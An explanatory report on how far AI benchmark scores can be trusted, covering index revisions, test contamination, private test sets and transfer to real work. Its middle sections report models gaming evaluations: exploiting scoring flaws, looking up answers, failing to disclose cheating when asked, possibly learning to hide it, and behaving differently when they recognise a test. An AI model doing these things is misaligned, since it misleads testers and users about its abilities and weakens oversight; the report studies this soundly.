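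| 4.2 | 4 September | 57 | 55 | About 51 |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 53 | 53 | 47 |

By the Monday after its release, Astra was tied for first place and six points ahead of its predecessor. The firm's article on Astra is now dated 9 September and gives only the later scores, so someone who looks up the launch result today may not realise it was different.

### Saturation

The main reason for the revisions was saturation. On a saturated test, the few remaining failures may come from faulty questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from version 4.2 of its index because models had saturated it. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was nearly saturated too. Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on its 89 tasks, so a better model could have passed only about eight more. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced it in the index on 7 September. Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% on the new version, leaving much more room for improvement.

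Saturated tests also hide progress when they are averaged into an index. If two models both score about 95% on a test with a 10% weight, that test adds about the same amount to both index scores, however different the models are in other ways. This could partly explain why Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were level at launch.

The firm said it also wanted longer, more realistic tasks. To make the results harder for developers to game, it raised the share of the index that uses private questions or answers from 20% to 40%.

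Saturation doesn't explain the whole change. Version 4.1 gave a 34% weight to the firm's category for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The category consisted of GDPval-AA and a simulated help desk at a bank, and version 4.2 cut the two tests' combined weight to 15%. There is no sign in the firm's Elo scale or published scores that GDPval-AA was saturated. Fable 5.1 had the highest GDPval-AA rating the firm had measured, and Astra was about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so cutting the test's weight helped Astra.

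Some of the other changes in version 4.2 favoured Fable 5.1 and some favoured Astra. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on AA-Briefcase, the largest addition. Astra did better on GDP.pdf, where it passed every criterion on 33.2% of attempts, compared with 26.2% for Fable 5.1. GDP.pdf has a weight of 10%, so that difference gave Astra a 0.7-point advantage on the index.

In version 4.3, Astra's seven-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributed another 0.7 points to the index. That lead could easily have been due to chance, and the index scores are rounded to whole numbers. The change from a two-point deficit to a tie therefore matters much less than the headline about a shared first place suggested.

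### The objection to changing the index after a launch

Critics accept that an index has to change as models improve, but they object that the firm changed it one day after Astra's launch, when it already knew how the new model had scored. Some users found the tie between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol implausible and suspected that it had prompted the revision.

The suspicion matters even if the new tests are better. A tester who re-examines an index only when a result looks wrong will correct the faults that produced surprising results and miss those that produced expected ones. Over time, the index will drift toward what people already believed and become less useful as a check on those beliefs. The firm can make this mistake in good faith, even without pressure from an investor with a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

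Artificial Analysis gives a different account. When it announced version 4.2, it wrote that it had been building parts of version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable through the recent launches. It said it released some of them early because models were improving so fast. With version 4.3, it added that each change "stands on its own merits".

This account has some support. The firm had revised the index shortly after a launch before, on 16 June, a week after the release of Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 64.9 at launch, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, and after the revision it scored 60 to GPT-5.5's 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That revision left the order unchanged and the gap about the same. New models were also arriving every few weeks, so the firm would have struggled to find a date that was not close to a launch.

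The firm could have avoided most of the criticism by announcing a schedule in advance and keeping to it, whatever the results. It could also have published scores on the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks. Readers would then have seen that Astra was five points behind on one reasonable set of tests and level on another, which is a fairer description than either number alone.

The September revisions do not show that Astra was worse than Fable 5.1. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond really were near their limits, and Astra has since done well on tests that joined the index in October. It led Terminal-Bench-Science with 63% and the hard subset of CritPt with 72%. But a score is weaker evidence when a firm chose the tests after seeing the results, as happened with the tie of 7 September.

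Filtering out easy questions can cause a smaller problem of the same kind. To make the hard subset of CritPt, the firm removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had all solved in all five attempts. A problem therefore stayed in the test if any of the seven failed it once, even through bad luck. If the firm scores the seven models on those same attempts, they are at a slight disadvantage compared with later models.

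### Comparing index numbers over time

Fable 5's scores show that an index number can mislead when its version isn't given. The June revision lowered the model's score to 60. In August, an update changed the models that mark some of the tests, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said raised scores slightly, and by 1 September Fable 5's score was 62. On 7 September it was 50. The model was as good in September as it had been in June, but a reader who compared its old score of 64.9 with Opus 5.5's 58 in October could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's models had got worse.

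The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who includes the index in an online gallery of models, records the date he collected each set of scores. His software also checks the index version before it updates a score, because scores from different versions may differ due to the tests as well as the models. He uses the index only as a broad check on a new release.

In October Artificial Analysis introduced the Progress Index, a separate measure for comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is at the same time. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models have taken both. The method works best if a single scale of ability can describe every model, which is doubtful when six models share the lead on nine tests.

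## Can a model score well without being able to do the work tested?

A benchmark score can be precise and still be too high. The model may have seen the test questions or answers during training (known as contamination). It may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would for a customer. Outside testers have some defence against each of these problems, but most defences take time, which is short before a launch.

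### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in the training data by accident. The model may then repeat an answer from memory, or find the solution more easily because the problem is familiar.

A developer can also train towards a known test without using its questions, by producing many practice tasks in the same format and rewarding the model for passing them. Some of the gain is real, because practising bug fixes makes a model better at fixing bugs. The score becomes misleading when the model improves much more on that format than on similar work that looks different. The effect can be large. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena's data, its win rate on a related test more than doubled.

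The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, which was long the standard coding test at model launches. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy the hidden tests that accompanied the real fix, without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and filtered out the faulty ones.

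On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents its evidence. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a specific parameter name that the task description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from a later release of the software.

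Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so knowledge of this kind could account for a gain of that size. GPT-5.2 may also have guessed some of the missing details correctly.

OpenAI then checked other developers' models for the same problem. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced a fix when given little more than the task's ID.

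GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks is convincing. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so nobody can correct the old scores for contamination.

Faulty tests made the contamination matter more. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4%, about 82 tasks. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details of the original fix and rejected other correct solutions. Others had tests for features the description did not mention.

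If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82 tasks, it could score at most about 84%, three points above the record at the time. Near that limit, remembering the original fix gives a model an advantage that better programming skill does not.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Frontier models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

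The top model's score of 80.3% is about 587 passes out of 731 tasks. OpenAI's automated review counted 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The review also found about 30 tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault, such as a test for something the description had left out. The model either guessed well on these or had information that the description didn't contain.

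An outside tester can't inspect a closed model's training data, but it can question the model about a benchmark, as OpenAI did, and drop any tests the model can recite. This detects only memorized tests, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar tasks would pass. Benchmark publishers can help by putting the files behind a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and keep them out of training. Both measures depend on developers wanting to avoid contamination.

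### Private test sets

A more reliable defence is to use tasks that developers have never seen. A private test set may keep the questions secret, or only the answers. Keeping only the answers secret gives weaker protection, because a developer can pay experts to solve the public questions.

ARC Prize divides its tasks into three groups. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. The fully private tasks are for its prize competition, and only a few trusted people have access to them. ARC Prize tests frontier models on a third, "semi-private" set, which isn't completely secret because the tasks have to be sent to developers' servers.

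ARC Prize requires developers to agree to keep none of this data, the condition that delayed Claude Fable 5's results. It also leaves web search off, because a search could reveal the tasks to others. It still expects some leakage, so it replaces the benchmark roughly once a year. It accepts commercial models on its main leaderboard only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that companies with many paying customers have to build models that are good at more than one test.

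ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. In the first ARC-AGI benchmark, the public tasks were easier, so models should score higher on them. If that gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder than the hidden ones, so a leak of the hidden games would widen the gap between the two scores rather than narrow it. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless did better on the public games. Familiarity with them could explain this, but so could chance, and ARC Prize tolerates a difference of up to 15 points when it checks outside submissions. The comparison also stops working once a benchmark is saturated, because a model that scores nearly 100% on both sets shows almost no gap, whether or not it has seen the tasks.

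Keeping a test private protects against contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the test's owner. Anyone could have done OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench tasks, because those tasks are public, but readers had to wait for Epoch AI to find the errors in its own FrontierMath problems.

### When the Intelligence Index became mostly private

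Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released on 27 October 2026, gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 40% in September. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led on release day and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later, which may be why some reports name a different leader.

Open-weight models fell much further behind the leader on version 5. On version 4.3, the best of them had trailed by three points. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and trailed by 12, and its developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights. The best models people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, four points below Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models.

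Developers of open models may have been training towards public tests, which would help their models less on private ones. But the new tests are also harder and many involve long tasks, which could widen a real difference in ability that the old tests had hidden. Artificial Analysis did not say which explanation it favours.

We can check part of this using the results on individual tests. The table compares the two models on four tests for which the firm gave enough figures. The last column is the difference multiplied by the test's weight in the index.

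| Test | Private questions or answers? | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 28% at most | At least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

The other five tests roughly cancel out. Nearly seven of the 12 points come from two tests that Artificial Analysis does not list as private, which is hard to explain if secrecy was the main cause. HLE-Diamond is the clearest case because developers have long been able to study Humanity's Last Exam, the source of its questions. Training towards public tests should have helped Kimi there, yet it scored 31 points below Opus 5.5. Terminal-Bench-Science is more ambiguous. It is public but so new that developers had little time to practise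 on it, so it may work almost like a private test.

There is also good evidence that version 5 stretches the differences between scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and 20 apart on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the range grew from 20 points to 29. A model has the same training at every effort setting, so contamination is unlikely to explain why the range grew. If the new tests stretched the old three-point gap by the same proportion, it would be four to six points, which leaves at least half of the 12-point gap unexplained. The rest could be because open models are especially weak at long tasks, or because their developers relied more on public tests.

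A gap of this size also existed in June, however, when only about 20% of the index was private. On version 4.1, the best open models scored 44 and the best model then available scored 56, according to Artificial Analysis. The three-point gap in September may have been the unusual one, though the models had changed in between.

Testing models on public and private questions of equal difficulty would separate the two explanations better. Artificial Analysis has made this possible for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by publishing a subset of questions whose difficulty it adjusted to match the private ones. If open models later do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, and closed models don't, the open models' developers have probably trained on the public questions.

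In October the firm removed questions from the same test that were already public or too easy. Scores fell by two points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. This is an early hint that some models may have scored well because they had seen the questions before. However, the firm did not say which models lost the most, and removing easy questions would also lower scores.

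Another check is to take an open and a closed model that tied on the old index and compare their results on each new test. If the open model falls behind only on private tests, training towards public tests is the likelier cause. If it falls behind on every long task, public or private, the tasks' difficulty is the likelier cause. The evidence so far favours harder tests as the larger cause, but it doesn't rule out some training towards the old ones.

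### Cheating during the test

Keeping a test secret does not stop a model from cheating, which means raising its score by exploiting flaws in the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task. Cheating in this sense does not require an intention to deceive.

In late 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, used a language model to search the logs of its past tests for cheating, and people checked the cases it found. Sometimes a tested model had found the answer during the test, for example on a website. Unlike contaminated training data, this can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. In other cases a model had satisfied the automatic marking without solving the problem.

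Successful cheating was fairly rare. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution and one in which o3 had. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found five in which o4-mini had passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Failed attempts were much more common, and every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge. The search could have missed cases, so the real numbers may be higher.

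*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that models had exploited faults in METR's scoring code. The models seemed to understand that users would not want this, and they disapproved of cheating when asked about it. A year later, cheating was frequent enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. In some runs, Sol used information about the answer or the hidden tests that it was not supposed to have. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, each treating these runs differently.

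| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same answers from Sol. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement of what the model can do.

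Counting the runs as failures gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because Sol probably could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful for someone who wants to use the model, because a program that only appears to work is a failure for the user too. But its uncertainty interval extends to 40 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours.

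METR also thinks the instructions in the harness and the wording of each task affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could find different amounts of cheating in the same model. The effort setting may also matter a little, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit tests more often when they reason for longer, with large differences between models. Developers usually advertise scores from the highest effort settings.

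### How testers catch it

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked for cheating in AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does.

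Asking a model whether it had cheated was a poor way to find out. Models often failed to mention what they had done, and when AISI asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better, because they often cheated without discussing it there. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI therefore has people read the records of the runs before it publishes a capability result. It also uses a language model to flag suspicious runs, though the model probably misses some. As far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated its published scores, but it can't be certain. Reading the records takes time, and AISI warned that pressure to publish quickly could leave testers unable to check their results properly. Readers have little way of knowing how thoroughly a launch-day score was checked.

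Testers can save some of this work by removing opportunities to cheat. CAISI let models use the internet in SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, and o3 used it to find newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office projects, models work without an internet connection. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine business software tasks, a model instead gets no points for a task if it breaks one of the rules, even if it finishes the rest. These rules only stop cheating that the designers thought of.

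### Comparing cheating rates

In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 tests of safety and reliability. One measures how often models cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gave the same figures. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

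If each of the 25 scenarios counts equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. Astra's lead over the two Claude models is smaller than that and may not mean much. The difference between Claude and Grok equals nearly 12 scenarios, which is much too large to dismiss.

Comparing these rates helps show which benchmark scores need checking. A high score from Gemini 3.8 Flash on an automatically marked coding test, for example, deserves a closer look than the same score from Astra. Subtracting the rates from benchmark scores would be a mistake, because a test of cheating needs situations where cheating is possible, so it will probably produce more cheating than an ordinary benchmark does.

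Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also does business with the industry, having tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's system card and developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's models did badly on cheating, so favouritism towards Nvidia is unlikely.

Astra's low rate is a sharp change from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating spoiled METR's measurement. OpenAI may have trained its newer models not to cheat, or the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR raised the second possibility in its report on Sol. It found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and wrote that if later models showed much less of it, they might have learned to hide it. Gray Swan's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but people reading the full records of Astra's runs might be able to.

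### Do models recognise tests?

METR noticed that Sol reasoned about the test environment it was in. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the person seemed to have a real problem to solve.

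The researchers scored the answers on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family, so today's models are probably better.

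A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, and Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that models notice tests without being asked. In six open-weight models, they found patterns of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But a second model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore probably underestimates how often it recognises one.

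Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more harmful requests and got better safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test made little difference to how reasoning models behaved.

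A crude, obviously harmful request is easy to refuse and to recognise as a test, so a model could remark on being tested and refuse without one causing the other. Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity directly. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Such interventions can have side effects, as when Heidari and colleagues changed one model's activity too strongly and it returned empty answers. Still, the experiments give good reason to think that test awareness improves some safety results.

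Heidari and colleagues describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside tester declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Scores for ability are less vulnerable to a model's awareness that it is being tested. Knowing that a physics problem comes from a benchmark does not help a model solve it. Awareness could lower a score if a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers have shown models can do. It could also raise a score if a model used its knowledge of the test to look for the answers. As an example, Li and colleagues cite a March 2026 Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The remedy for this, as for other cheating, is to read the records and remove access to the answers.

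Contamination can also help a model recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes memory as one route to this awareness, in which a model recalls a well-known benchmark such as SWE-bench from its training data. New private tasks remove that clue, but a model may still recognise the format.

Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare with its test scenarios. If a model can tell the two apart, the testers can find out whether the task or the simulated environment revealed the test, and they can fix an unrealistic environment. Some tasks will always look suspicious, because the institute tests for dangers that arise in high-stakes work, which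 developers probably don't yet give to models. A model that knew this could reasonably guess that it was being tested.

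## Do benchmark scores predict how useful a model is at work?

A model can score well on benchmark questions that were not in its training data and still disappoint the people who use it. Psychologists who design tests for people treat this as a question of validity. A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A company that picks a model for its coding score is concluding that the model will help its programmers, and the score may not support that conclusion.

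Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the main reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict usefulness at work. Most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, tasks often depend on other tasks and people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A few researchers have measured how well benchmark performance carries over to these conditions.

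### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR tested this for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February. On the benchmark, a code change only has to pass automatic tests, but in a real project a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) also has to agree to merge it.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. It did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

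The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, so reviewers sometimes turn down good code. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%. The adjusted merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The 68% figure is based on only 47 human fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. By a rough calculation, the gap is between 18 and 30 points across that range, so the main finding holds.

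The results for individual models are more useful to someone comparing scores.

| Model | Tasks passed, out of 95 | What the maintainers' reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 | The weakest model in the study |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable changes, but also more that did not really fix the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable changes, though more failed only on code quality |
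| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly an improvement in code quality |

The amount of code that maintainers would accept increased greatly as scores rose from 30 to 51 tasks, but hardly at all from 51 to 60. The last three models scored within three tasks of each other, yet the maintainers found clear differences in how well the models wrote code.

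METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions would probably have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR also made review easier for the models by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and today's models probably do better. The gap seemed to widen over time, but METR considers the evidence for this weak, and the trend was not statistically significant among models that had held the record.

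METR may have slightly underestimated the models because it assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests. OpenAI's audit found that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. METR checked 27 tasks for this problem and found one case. Correcting for it made little difference, though 27 tasks is a small sample.

An earlier METR comparison used harder tasks, on which the human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with 17 in the merge study. METR staff reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. The merge study is better evidence because its reviewers were maintainers who did not know which code came from a model, but the earlier work suggests that the problem is not confined to small fixes.

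### Do programmers work faster with AI?

Code that needs corrections can still save time, so METR also ran a randomised trial with the models of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took about 19% longer with the tools, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

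METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models made developers materially faster, but METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. This left the tasks on which AI helped least, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of how much they get done.

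Model scores rose a lot between the two studies, and developers went from losing time with the models to saving it. This is good evidence that higher scores can bring real benefits, but two studies can't show how much time a given number of points will save.

### What METR's chart leaves out

People often use METR's time horizon to make claims about real jobs because it is expressed in hours of human work. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, acknowledged several differences between their tasks and real ones. In their tasks, a computer can score the result, and the model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents. It rarely faces tight limits on resources and can usually recover from a mistake. Its surroundings seldom change unless it changes them.

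Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 such factors and compared the messier half with the tidier half. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the messier half should have supplied the headline result, because those tasks are closer to real software work. None of the models Kwa and colleagues tested succeeded on more than 30% of them. Todd, in *The most important graph in AI*, replies that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that continues, models will succeed on messy tasks later than on tidy ones, but they will still get there. However, even the messiest tasks in the set were much tidier than original research.

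Witkin also objects to how METR measured human times. In the original version of the test, most tasks that took longer than a minute had only about three successful human attempts each, by people recruited mainly through METR staff's professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded slow work, but it also paid a bonus to whoever finished fastest. On a task that took four hours on average, the bonus was worth four hours' pay, while taking an extra hour earned one more hour's pay. It is unclear which incentive was stronger.

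Errors in the human times would change every model's horizon in much the same way, so they affect the estimated hours far more than the models' ranking. Memorised answers could distort comparisons between models more. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families in the main part of the original test, and 11 of them had published solutions. A newer model may have seen more of those solutions than an older one, in which case some of its apparent progress would come from memorisation.

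METR warns against most misreadings of its time horizons. Its human testers were skilled but new to each task, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer than by an employee who knows the project. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work. It explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every job that fills an eight-hour day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar.

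In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

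### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark trends with what AI companies report about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that models at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent tasks would take a person about nine minutes. Benchmark trends predicted tasks 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

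His main sources are OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and an update released under the same main title on 18 November. OpenAI used an AI system to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents completed on their own. The other two come from fitting the curve that METR uses for time horizons to those figures, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

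| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The calculation supports Naam's estimate for OpenAI. The exact match is a coincidence, since he raised his figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools, and a curve through two points gives only a rough estimate for much shorter tasks. But 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes is plausible.

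Naam's comparison is less reliable. The 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of about nine hours, which he derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which would make the gap about 15-fold. METR's human times also come from people new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, this difference could account for much of the gap.

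The gap between benchmarks and real work also depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, the calculated length for OpenAI's tasks in October is a little over two hours, about a fifth of METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, though cheating made that estimate unreliable. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, since OpenAI's researchers had stronger models than Sol by then. On real work, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, but agents also fail at many short ones, perhaps because the request was vague or a tool did not work. The gap is therefore much bigger for users who need reliable results than for those who can check the work and try again.

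Naam also argues that the gap is growing. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points double the 80% horizon, so task lengths should have grown nearly fourfold between March and October. By the calculation above, they grew about 2.6-fold at 50% success and only 1.3-fold at 80%. Naam is right that reliable work has lagged far behind the benchmarks, but work that succeeds half the time has lagged much less.

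Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could distort both trends. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from such changes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures overstate progress if researchers began giving agents easier tasks within each length, and understate it if they began giving harder ones as the models improved, which seems at least as likely.

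Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, but that people remained involved.

### The case for trusting the scores

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania used the main chart from Naam's article to answer a critic who had pointed out that METR's time horizons, the Epoch index and a test of AI research called RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth. The critic's point is reasonable, because it would be odd for so many different tests to improve together if the models were only getting better at tests.

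Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Naam's own rule of thumb, that an index built from many tests could roughly predict how long a software task a model would manage, depends on this pattern. The simplest explanation is that the scores share a common cause, a general ability that improves as developers train larger models with better methods. That ability should also help with work that no benchmark covers.

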